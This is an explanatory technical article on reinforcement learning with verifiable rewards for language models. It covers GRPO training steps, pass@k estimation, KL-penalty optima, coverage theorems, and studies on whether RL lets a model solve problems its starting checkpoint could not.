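# Reasoning priors: what a language model must already do before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

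## How outcome-reward training works and what a reasoning prior is

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes a solution, the program checks the final answer, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model to make successful solutions more likely. Nobody shows the model how to solve the problems. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of a textbook on post-training, Lambert names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first models trained successfully with this method. Both write out long working before they answer.

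The same training can improve different models by very different amounts. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, each with about three billion parameters, on the 24 game. The player of this game must use arithmetic to make 24 from four whole numbers. Before training, Qwen solved 4.3% of the test puzzles and Llama 2.7%, a gap within the margin of error. After 500 steps of the same training, Qwen solved 48.0% and Llama 20.7%. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) had found a similar gap, about 60% against 30%, between two close relatives of these models on a related game.

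What a model brings to RL seems to depend on the task, so Qwen may not be the better learner in general. When Agashe and colleagues trained the same two models to spell words backwards, Llama rose from 20.0% to 95.7% and Qwen only from 4.3% to 51.0%. Llama's higher starting score makes this result less surprising.

### From pretraining to RL

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), given the text so far. It produces a response by drawing one token after another from these probabilities. In pretraining, developers set the probabilities by training the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text.

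*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the later stages unusually fully, because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo models along with the finished ones. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Mid-training then used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. A further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, extended the length of text the model could handle. The result is a base model, but it is less raw than the name suggests because the Olmo team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the mid-training data.

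Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example responses. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the team added preference tuning, which uses pairs of better and worse responses, and finished with RLVR.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, write the objectives of SFT and RL in a form that makes them easy to compare. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to response y on problem x. SFT maximises

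Σ log π(y | x)

over a fixed collection of problems and responses. RL maximises

Σ E[R(x, y)], with y drawn from π(· | x),

where R is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. What separates the two is the origin of y. In SFT a person or another model supplied it, so it can contain steps that the model in training would never have produced. In RL, y is a rollout, a complete response sampled from the model itself. RL can make rollouts like it more or less common, but it receives no information about a solution that never comes up.

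Developers can start RL from a base model or a fine-tuned one, and DeepSeek-AI (2025) did both in *DeepSeek-R1*. For R1-Zero, it ran RL directly on its base model. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, it first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning before starting RL. Starting directly from a base model is less common outside mathematics. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that open projects on coding and visual reasoning usually start from an instruction-tuned model, because RL on a base model tends to be unstable and achieve little.

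The starting checkpoint is the exact version of the model from which an RL run begins. R1-Zero's starting checkpoint is the base model, while R1's has already been trained on the SFT examples.

### One training step

Most RLVR on mathematics uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, or a later variant. A single step for one problem works as follows.

1. Sample a group of rollouts from the current model. DeepSeek-AI used 16 per problem for R1-Zero.
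2. Check each one. For a mathematics problem a short program extracts the final answer, which the prompt asks the model to put in a box, and compares it with the known answer. In Lambert's example the problem is to add the primes below 20, and any response that ends in 77 earns a reward of 1. For code, the checker runs the submitted program against a set of tests.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward.
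4. Divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage, A = (r − mean) / std.
5. Update the model, raising the probability of every token in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowering it in those with a negative one.

Take eight rollouts, two of them correct. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each incorrect one −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The positive and negative advantages cancel out, as they always do: GRPO only ever compares a rollout with its neighbours. The same arithmetic gives these values for other groups of eight:

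| Correct out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

In the top and bottom rows every reward equals the mean, so the numerator is zero and the problem contributes nothing to learning from rewards. (Software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

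GRPO limits how far training moves the model in two ways. It compares each token's new probability with the one it had when the model produced the rollout, and once that ratio leaves a set range, a clipping rule removes the incentive to push it further. A separate penalty usually discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. The older algorithm PPO has similar limits but needs a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves memory.

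Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticize step 4 in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that are nearly always failed or nearly always solved, as the rows for one and seven correct illustrate. They also object that the original formula divides by the length of each response, which reduces the penalty for long wrong answers. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, drops both divisions.

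For the question of priors, these details matter less than how coarse the reward is. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. A correct answer gets the same reward whether the model reached it by careful deduction or by trial and error, and training reinforces a pointless detour on the way to 77 as much as the addition.

### The prior as a distribution over ways of reasoning

Most problems allow more than one approach. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) uses a task where the model must recover an unknown input from an observed output. It can derive the input algebraically, work through cases, or try every candidate until one fits, and a correct answer earns the same reward whichever approach it uses. A model that attempts such a problem many times will use some approaches often, others rarely, and some perhaps never. The reasoning prior is the starting checkpoint's probability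 of using each available approach on a given problem.

Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, put this into a simple formula. They split a response into two stages. The model first selects a reasoning pattern r for the question q, with probability π(r | q), and then produces an answer a, with probability π(a | r, q). The chance of a correct answer is therefore

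P(correct | q) = Σ π(r | q) × P(correct | r, q),

summed over all the patterns. The formula is a simplification, because real responses change course halfway and someone has to decide what counts as one pattern. For two of their tasks Chen, Li and Zou had another language model sort the responses into types. But it does show why a prior is not the same thing as accuracy.

Suppose one checkpoint uses method A, which succeeds 10% of the time, on 90% of its attempts, and method B, which succeeds 80% of the time, on the other 10%. Its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 17%. A second checkpoint uses only method C, which succeeds 17% of the time, so both would get the same benchmark score. RL could raise the first checkpoint's accuracy to 80% just by shifting its attempts from A to B, whereas the second can improve only by getting better at C or finding a new method by chance.

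Krishnamurthy and colleagues produced a real case of this. They fine-tuned one small model into three versions that differed in the solution methods they had been shown, and all three scored about 80% on short symbolic arithmetic problems. After the same RL on longer problems, the two versions shown a single method levelled off at roughly 50% and 60%, while the version shown both passed 95%.

Factual knowledge is a different thing again. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) includes questions about what would have happened had something been otherwise. A standard method for these is to build a "twin network", which sets the actual and the hypothetical situation side by side. In the responses that the researchers reviewed, the models never tried to build one, either before or after RLVR. Such a model might still define a twin network correctly if someone asked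 for the definition. The prior concerns what turns up in the working. (The same paper uses the phrase "reasoning prior" more narrowly, for the advantage that models have at the outset when the prompt has them reason before answering.)

The instructions in a prompt are harder to separate from the prior, because they change what the model produces without changing the model. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) uses this effect deliberately, with a template that describes a strategy, such as planning ahead or finding an analogous problem, and instructs the model to use it as its main approach. A prompt can also have a large effect by accident. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks when prompted with only the question, but 0.0% when they wrapped the question in the conversation template from DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Even one word can matter. In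 *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues forced a base model to open every response with "Alright", and its accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain that RL had achieved.

A prior's probabilities depend on the prompt, so a comparison of two checkpoints means little unless the prompt suits both. Otherwise, the apparent gain from RL may come from compensating for a bad template. Ettinger and colleagues guarded against this by choosing a simple prompt for each subject before they ran RL on the Olmo base model. But good prompting cannot replace a good prior. On the 24 game, Agashe and colleagues found that adding solved examples to the prompt raised Qwen's score only from 4.3% to 6.7%, and Llama's from 2.7% to 4.0%.

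### Measuring reach with pass@k

Ordinary accuracy is the chance that one attempt succeeds. To find out what a model can produce at all, researchers allow it several attempts and measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), one model solved 37.7% of the programming problems with one attempt and 77.5% within a hundred.

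Drawing exactly k answers and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute for each problem

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k answers out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to pick k answers that are all wrong. The fraction is the chance that a random selection of k contains no correct answer. For the eight rollouts above, with two correct, pass@4 is 1 − C(6, 4) / C(8, 4) = 1 − 15/70 ≈ 0.79, while pass@1 is 0.25, the plain accuracy.

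The estimator with C(n, k) is unbiased. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which uses the observed accuracy c/n directly, gives 1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68 here. Its estimates are too low on average because the formula is curved, so errors in the observed accuracy do not cancel. Chen, Tworek and colleagues used n = 200 for values of k up to 100.

A high pass@k does not by itself make a model useful, since a user still has to find the right answer among the wrong ones. In mathematics, pass@k also counts lucky guesses, where the reasoning is faulty but the number is right, so Yue and colleagues read samples of the reasoning by hand. k also has to be realistic, because with astronomically many attempts even random tokens would spell out a proof. RL depends on a model's effective support, the solutions it produces often enough to be found within a feasible number of samples.

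### Countdown, and what a good prior might consist of

Several of the experiments on priors use Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few given numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. Gandhi and colleagues give the example of 25, 30, 3 and 4 with a target of 32. One solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The sum 25 + 3 + 4 also makes 32 but leaves out the 30. Some versions of the game allow this, including the easier one that Chen, Li and Zou use, which has only addition and subtraction. Countdown suits research on RL because a program can check any answer immediately, and the game takes planning and search but hardly any mathematical knowledge.

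Researchers have proposed four things that could make up a good prior. The first is complete solutions within reach, meaning that the checkpoint already writes out a full solution such as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 occasionally, and RL makes it do so regularly. The second is reasoning behaviours, such as noticing that 30 + 4 is already too high and going back to try something else, which can help even a model that has rarely solved a puzzle. The third is a repertoire of strategies. A model that works backwards can see that 32 is 8 × 4 and then needs only to make 8 from the other three numbers, while one that works forwards combines numbers and sees where they lead. If a checkpoint can do both, RL can favour either one. The fourth is primitives, the single component skills such as reliable subtraction or multiplication, from which RL might assemble longer solutions that the starting checkpoint never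 produced whole.

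## Why RL depends on solutions the model can already sample

A simple argument leads to the conclusion that RLVR cannot take a model beyond its reasoning prior. It has three premises:

1. An outcome reward teaches a model only through the successes it samples.
2. A problem that the model almost never solves yields no successes.
3. Training on other problems does not make that problem solvable.

If all three premises are true, RL can make a model more reliable on problems it already solves sometimes, but can never enable it to solve new ones. The first two premises are largely arithmetic and hold up well for current algorithms. Researchers disagree about the third. A language model uses the same weights for every problem, so an update that makes one solution more likely also changes what the model writes elsewhere, including on problems it has never solved.

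### Learning from failure alone

*Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) sets out the algebra behind the first premise. Leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty (the one that discourages drift from a reference copy), the GRPO gradient on one problem is a sum over every token of every rollout:

Σ A × ∇ log π(token | preceding text)

Here A is the rollout's advantage and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would make the token more likely. If every rollout fails, every A is zero and so is the sum.

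GRPO penalises wrong answers only when it has sampled a right one to compare them with. An algorithm could also penalise them when every sample is wrong, but this would only shift probability to other answers, nearly all of which are wrong too.

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tests several methods for training a model that never samples a correct solution. The task was to write out the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph, with ten branches of ten nodes each, to a named end point. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never succeeded. Plain RL with Dr. GRPO did not help, and neither did three more elaborate methods. The first, VinePPO, scores each step of a response by sampling continuations from before and after it, but none of the continuations succeeded, so every step scored zero. The second takes the continuations from a different model. When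 that model could solve 65% or 85% of these graphs, at least half the steps received a non-zero score, but the model being trained often ended up repeating characters. The third optimises for at least one success in N attempts. It put such large negative weights on failures that the responses again broke down. A stronger KL penalty prevented the breakdown, but the model still never succeeded.

All four methods worked on a small graph with three branches of three nodes, which the model could solve about 20% of the time at the start. This makes a simple programming error unlikely. However, the experiment used only one small model and one artificial task, and the researchers had to write some of the methods' code themselves, so a cleverer method might still succeed.

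### How often a problem gives any signal

Suppose each rollout on a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. A group of G rollouts is all correct with probability p^G and all wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. GRPO learns nothing from either, so the chance that the group is informative is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

For groups of eight this gives:

| Success rate p | All correct | All wrong | Informative |
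|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99.2% |
| 0.1 | under 0.001% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| 0.001 | practically 0% | 99.2% | 0.8% |

In the bottom row, only about one group in 125 is informative. A run that revisits the problem 50 times draws 400 rollouts and has a 33% chance of producing even one success. If p is one in a million, that chance is 0.04%.

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) defines a success rate below which most groups are uninformative. For groups of eight, this threshold is about 8%, which is not especially low for a hard problem. At the worst point of training in the paper's experiments, 85% of groups produced no gradient.

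Larger groups help most with problems of moderate difficulty. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that with 16 rollouts, the chance that every rollout fails drops to 18.5% at p = 0.1. At p = 0.001, it is still 98.4%. When p is very small, the chance of an informative group is roughly G × p, so doubling the group size doubles both that chance and the compute needed for sampling.

Rare successes also provide a poor training signal. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that when only one rollout in a group is correct, the part of the update that comes from success depends on that single response, with no other correct responses to average out its quirks.

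In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), checkpoints with more all-wrong groups performed worse, with a correlation of −0.86. This fits the premise but only weakly supports it, because a worse model fails more often whatever the cause.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

The arithmetic so far concerns what a model can learn from a limited number of samples. For the usual objective, we can also say exactly what RL would do with unlimited samples.

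Let π0 be the starting checkpoint and r the reward. RL with a KL penalty maximises, for each problem x,

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π0), with y drawn from π(· | x),

where KL(π ‖ π0) = Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π0(y | x)] measures how far the new model has moved from the old one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) derives the optimum in a few lines. Define a new distribution

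π*(y | x) = π0(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at π = π*.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the optimum multiplies the probability of every correct response by exp(1/β)/Z and that of every wrong one by 1/Z. If one correct solution was ten times as common as another before training, it is still ten times as common afterwards. A response with probability zero stays at zero. But the odds of success grow by a factor of exp(1/β). If the checkpoint solves a problem once in a million attempts, β = 0.1 gives a factor of about 22,000 and raises the success rate to 2.2%, while β = 0.05 gives a factor of about 485 million and raises it to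 99.8%. Prakash and Buvanesh give 0.001 as the current standard for β, so in practice the penalty hardly limits what the ideal update could achieve.

*SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) argues that the penalty keeps rare correct solutions out of reach because it scales each solution in proportion to its starting probability. It cites a theorem that any solution the trained model produces with more than some minimum probability is one the reference model already produced with more than that probability. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) derives nearly the reverse for the ideal update, which makes every correct response at least as likely as before. No solved problem can then drop below the minimum, more can rise above it, and pass@k cannot fall. The two results are compatible because the theorem in *SAGE* assumes that the minimum is so low that rollouts would miss solutions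 below it. The limit therefore comes from sampling, together with the contested third premise, which the theorem assumes without stating, that updates on other responses will not happen to make the rare ones more common.

Actual runs can end up far from this optimum. Without a penalty, a model that always gives the same correct solution earns as much reward as one that alternates between ten correct ones. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward itself pushes a model towards a single outcome, and that the KL term only counteracts this push. The ratio rule also applies only to responses with equal rewards. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) applies the same formula to whole strategies, each with its own average reward. If two strategies start equally common and succeed 90% and 80% of the time,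 with β = 0.01 the optimum favours the better one by exp(0.1/0.01), or about 22,000 to 1.

### Effective support

The support of a model is the set of responses to which it gives a probability above zero. RL cannot add to this set, since a response with zero probability never comes up. For a language model, however, the statement is true and nearly empty. The model converts a score for each token into a probability with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total. Exponentials are never zero. As Wu and colleagues point out, every finite string that the generation rules permit therefore has some positive probability, and that includes a correct solution to any problem that has one. (Some sampling settings discard the least likely tokens, which does create zeros, but the user can switch them off.)

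A useful definition needs a threshold. Lee and colleagues count a correct response only if its probability exceeds some ε. This works poorly for long answers. If a model gives each token of a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.9, the probability of that exact text is about 10⁻⁴⁶, even when the model solves the problem every time in slightly different words. Wu and colleagues instead compare ε with the total probability of all correct responses to a question. Effective support is similar, but it uses a separate total for each solution, adding up the probabilities of all the responses that carry it out.

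Whether a model can sample a solution is a matter of degree. If a solution has probability 0.003 per sample, a thousand samples will include it at least once about 95% of the time. That falls to about 63% for a probability of 0.001 and less than 10% for 0.0001. A researcher testing a checkpoint may draw thousands of answers to each question, while GRPO draws eight or sixteen before moving on, so the test can find solutions that training misses.

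Failures alone can never prove that a solution is absent. Wu and colleagues give the standard bound. After n failures and no successes, one can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. For 8,192 failures the bound is 0.037%, so the true rate could be one in 3,000 or one in a billion. For 64 failures the bound is 4.6%, and at that rate a group of eight samples would still be informative about 31% of the time.

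### Theorems on coverage

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, asked whether a better algorithm could avoid this dependence on the base model. They count two costs, the number of responses an algorithm draws and the number of rewards it looks up. The base model enters through its coverage coefficient,

C = max π*(y | x) / π0(y | x),

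where π* is the KL optimum from above and the maximum is over all problems and responses. C is roughly the number of responses one must draw from the base model before a good one appears by chance. With a 0/1 reward and a weak penalty, it is close to 1 divided by the base model's success rate on its hardest problem, so a one-in-a-million problem gives a C of about a million.

Their main lower bound offers any algorithm in this framework two options. It can look up the rewards of at least an eighth of all possible responses, which is hopeless for text. Otherwise the number of responses it draws must be at least of the order of

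min{exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C},

where d is the number of features that describe a response and the rewards are scaled to a maximum of 1. The proof hides a single good response among a great many bad ones. An algorithm can look for a setting of the weights that favours the hidden response, which takes time exponential in d, or it can go on sampling from the base model until the response turns up, which takes about C draws.

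The bound is on computation, not the amount of feedback. An earlier algorithm, XPO, adds a bonus for exploration and needs few reward look-ups however poor the coverage, but nobody has shown that its updates can run in a reasonable time. Foster and colleagues designed an algorithm that also needs few look-ups and has a running time that grows only polynomially with C. Good coverage is therefore necessary for efficient computation and, in this setting, also sufficient.

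This is a worst-case bound, though, and it assumes that the features are fixed and training adjusts only their weights. The construction also uses a single problem, so it does not show whether practice on other problems would help.

Foster and colleagues also found that the bound is less severe if an algorithm can restart from any point in a partial response and the ideal model has a suitable form. The coverage of single tokens then replaces the coverage of whole responses. Suppose a solution takes 20 choices between two equally likely options. Only about one complete response in a million gets them all right, but the right option comes up half the time at each choice. Standard GRPO doesn't get this benefit because it always samples from the beginning and rewards only the finished response.

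A single worst-case number is a crude description of a model. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, use a profile instead:

Cov_N = the probability that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N, with y drawn from π,

where π is a source of good responses and π̂ is the model. If Cov_1000 is 0.05, then 5% of what the source would write is at least a thousand times rarer in the model. Chen and colleagues prove that a good profile is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N, the method of drawing N responses and keeping the best. For GRPO they say only that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary". Nobody has yet proved for the algorithm that people actually use what Foster and colleagues proved for their framework.

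The profile also explains why average next-token loss, the usual measure of pretraining, can be a poor predictor of how well RL will work. The loss averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a few extreme cases can dominate it. A model that gives probability zero to one response in a thousand has infinite loss, even if it covers the other 999 well. In an experiment on graph problems, the model's fit to its training data improved steadily while its coverage sometimes got worse.

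### Whether other problems help

Prakash and Buvanesh solved the problem on their star graphs without changing the algorithm. They mixed in an equal number of graphs with five branches of five nodes, which the model could sometimes solve, and the model then learned to solve the ten-by-ten graphs as well with plain Dr. GRPO. A model trained only on the five-by-five graphs reached about 65% on the larger ones, so the third premise is false on this task.

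The choice of easier problems mattered a great deal. Graphs with two branches of five nodes did not help, because the model learned to check two branches and then answer. Graphs with five branches of two nodes also did not help, because the model could solve them by looking up a single entry in the list of connections and never learned to back out of a wrong branch. In both cases, it learned to solve the easy half of the training set but kept failing the hard half. A mixture of all four kinds worked, which is useful when one cannot tell in advance which problems will transfer.

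Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, offer a theory of why the gaps between difficulty levels matter. They analyse a one-layer transformer that can already carry out each operation in a chain and only has to learn which one comes next. Beyond a critical chain length, the gradient at the start of training is exponentially small, so the model learns almost nothing from long problems alone. If the training set also contains shorter chains, and each level is only a modest factor longer than the one before, the gradient from each level lasts until the next becomes learnable. Larger jumps lead to long plateaus and sudden improvements. They saw the same pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers. Models trained on a gradual range of lengths improved steadily, but when the gaps were wide, progress on longer multiplications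 stalled, sometimes permanently.

Real mathematics problems do not divide so neatly into levels, and the evidence from them is mixed. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) took 2,000 competition problems and found 147 that Qwen3-1.7B failed in all 64 attempts. They then ran GRPO on the full set for 1,200 steps. Pass@8 on the 147 hard problems rose from 2.2% to about 24% within 400 steps and then stopped rising. At the end of training, the model still had no success on more than three quarters of them, which is roughly what we would expect from the third premise.

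The remaining quarter is harder to interpret. The model could fail a problem 64 times and still have a success rate of a few per cent, so it may have occasionally solved some of these problems during training. A held-out set of 22 problems, which the model had also failed 64 times, gives stronger evidence. The same GRPO run raised average accuracy on these problems from 0.6% to 23.9%. Since they were not in the training data, the gain must have come from training on other problems. The set is small, and part of the gain may come from the model finishing within the length limit more often, but the result is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the premise.

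Zhu and Han also tested whether a lack of successes was holding the model back. They put part of a stronger model's solution in the prompt as a hint. With a quarter of the solution, pass@8 on the 147 problems rose from 2.2% to 34.0%, and with half of it to 53.6%. They then ran RL on just 128 of these problems and withdrew the hints as the model improved. Accuracy on the held-out 22 reached 31.8%, higher than after GRPO on all 2,000 problems. Because the hints came from another model, this doesn't contradict the argument about unaided RL. It does suggest that the model could learn to solve many of these problems once it had some successes to learn from.

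### Successes that reward the wrong steps

Shared weights can also do harm. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, describe a model that already has a set of skills and must learn which to apply at each step of a solution. They define the task-advantage ratio of a skill at a given step as

ρ = P(correct answer | the model uses the skill there) / P(correct answer | it does not).

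On average, RL makes the skill more likely at that step if ρ is above 1 and less likely if ρ is below 1. If the right skill has a clear advantage at every step, and keeps it as the model improves, training provably converges on the right sequence. The number of updates needed grows with the square of the number of steps, and rises steeply if the model is initially unlikely to choose the right skills. The quadratic growth is encouraging for long solutions, but the theorem doesn't count the samples the model draws before each update until it finds a correct answer.

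The advantage can also be very small. Suppose the answer is the parity of an unknown subset of d bits. A wrong subset still gives the right answer half the time, so for a model that starts out guessing, the advantage of a right step is only about 1/2^(d−1), and learning can take exponentially long.

In the most striking example, the prior decides whether RL succeeds at all. The prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two digits, each of them 1 or 2. The checker accepts 1, 1 after either prompt, but accepts 2, 2 only if the prompt was 1. It rejects every mixed answer. Writing 1 twice is therefore always right, and writing 2 twice is right half the time. Let p be the initial probability of writing 1 at each step. A model that writes 1 at one step succeeds if it also writes 1 at the other, which has probability p. A model that writes 2 succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2.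 The ratio is

ρ = 2p / (1 − p),

which is above 1 exactly when p is above 1/3. Barzilai and colleagues prove that, with unlimited samples per update, training ends at 100% accuracy if p starts above 1/3 and at 50% if it starts below.

Two checkpoints on either side of that threshold can have almost the same initial accuracy, p² + (1 − p)²/2, which is 33.5% for p = 0.3 and 34.0% for p = 0.4. Both models sample plenty of successes, but the one with p = 0.3 settles on writing 2 twice and never recovers. The first premise is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because the successes also have to favour the right steps.

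This model gets trapped because it has to use the same probabilities for both prompts, so the rewards for 2, 2 after a prompt of 1 worsen its answers after a prompt of 2. A model that could treat the prompts separately would escape. Rubin and Ringel (2026) prove a more general result of this kind in *RLVR Landscapes for Iterated Multiplications Can Be Benign*. They show that simple models trained on chains of multiplications face no poor local optima if the inputs are independent of each other and the model can follow a different rule at each position. Traps can reappear when the model must reuse one rule at every position or the inputs are correlated.

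Training can fail even without traps. Rubin and Ringel attribute this partly to noisy gradients and partly to large regions where every policy earns the same reward, which leaves the model no signal for how to improve. They also trained a transformer from scratch, rewarding only the final token. It failed when the term that keeps its choices random was weak or moderate. When that term was strong and a curriculum provided a usable signal, the transformer often learned the task perfectly.

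## Whether RL makes new problems solvable: evidence from repeated sampling

Zhu and Han's held-out problems are a small example of RL improving a model on problems it had almost never solved. To see how common this is, researchers give the starting checkpoint and the RL-trained model the same large number of attempts at each test problem and compare their pass@k. If RL only makes existing solutions more frequent, the RL-trained model's lead should shrink as k grows, because the starting checkpoint will eventually find the same solutions. If RL makes new problems solvable, some of the lead should remain.

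### Where the pass@k curves cross

Yue and colleagues made this comparison in April 2025 for mathematics, code and visual reasoning. For mathematics they mainly used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. Another group had already trained versions of these models with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH, two standard collections of school and competition problems. Yue and colleagues drew up to 128 answers per problem on the larger benchmarks and up to 1,024 on the small competition sets AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The base and trained versions of each model got the same prompt, without solved examples, and could use up to 16,384 tokens per answer.

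The RL-trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32B base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. Two stronger RL-trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, started up to nearly 30 points ahead on AIME 2024 but also fell behind. The results for code and visual reasoning followed the same pattern.

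A hypothetical example shows how the pass@k curves of a base model and its RL-trained version can cross. Suppose the base model solves each of ten problems on 10% of its attempts. RL raises the rate to 90% on eight of them and lowers it to zero on the other two. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 72%, but at k = 64 the base model reaches 99.9% while the RL-trained model stays at 80%. If RL had left the rate on those two problems at 10%, the curves would have converged without crossing. A crossing is therefore evidence that the model lost the ability to solve some problems during RL, but it doesn't show whether the model also became able to solve new ones.

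For some tests, Yue and colleagues list the problems that each model solved. The 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On a range of problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the starting checkpoint solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, including one that the starting checkpoint did not solve.

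They also ran GRPO themselves on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH collection, starting from Qwen2.5-7B, and tested the model at intervals on those problems and on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
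| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By the end of training, the model could solve about 43 fewer of the 821 test problems within 256 samples. After step 150, most of the improvement in pass@1 was on the training problems, while pass@256 fell on both sets. The choice of algorithm made little difference to pass@256 on the test problems, which was between 67.0% and 69.7% after 150 steps with each of six algorithms. Sampling the RL-trained model at a higher temperature, to make its output as varied as the base model's, recovered only part of the loss in pass@256.

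A smaller experiment also suggests that the base model could already solve many of the problems that RL appears to make solvable. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, and got right after RL. With random sampling instead, the base model solved these problems on 23.5% of attempts, and solved each of the 29 at least once within 64 attempts.

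Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model bounds what RLVR can achieve. Part of their evidence is that RL-trained models' responses have low perplexity under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a low value means the base model assigns the text a high probability. This is weak evidence, because it covers only two problems and a rare but decisive step may barely change the average. If one token in a 1,000-token solution has a probability of one in a million, it raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

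Distillation, which is SFT on a stronger model's reasoning, gave a different result from RL. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, stayed well above its base model across the whole pass@k curve. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) makes a similar comparison on problems that base models fail to solve in 1,024 attempts. With the same number of attempts, RL-trained models solved only a modest share of these problems, while models distilled from a stronger teacher solved a larger share. So the small models could learn more than RL had taught them, which suggests that RL gave them too few successful solutions to learn from.

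### Lucky guesses

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. A model's guesses are not uniformly random, but luck could still inflate a base model's pass@k on this benchmark.

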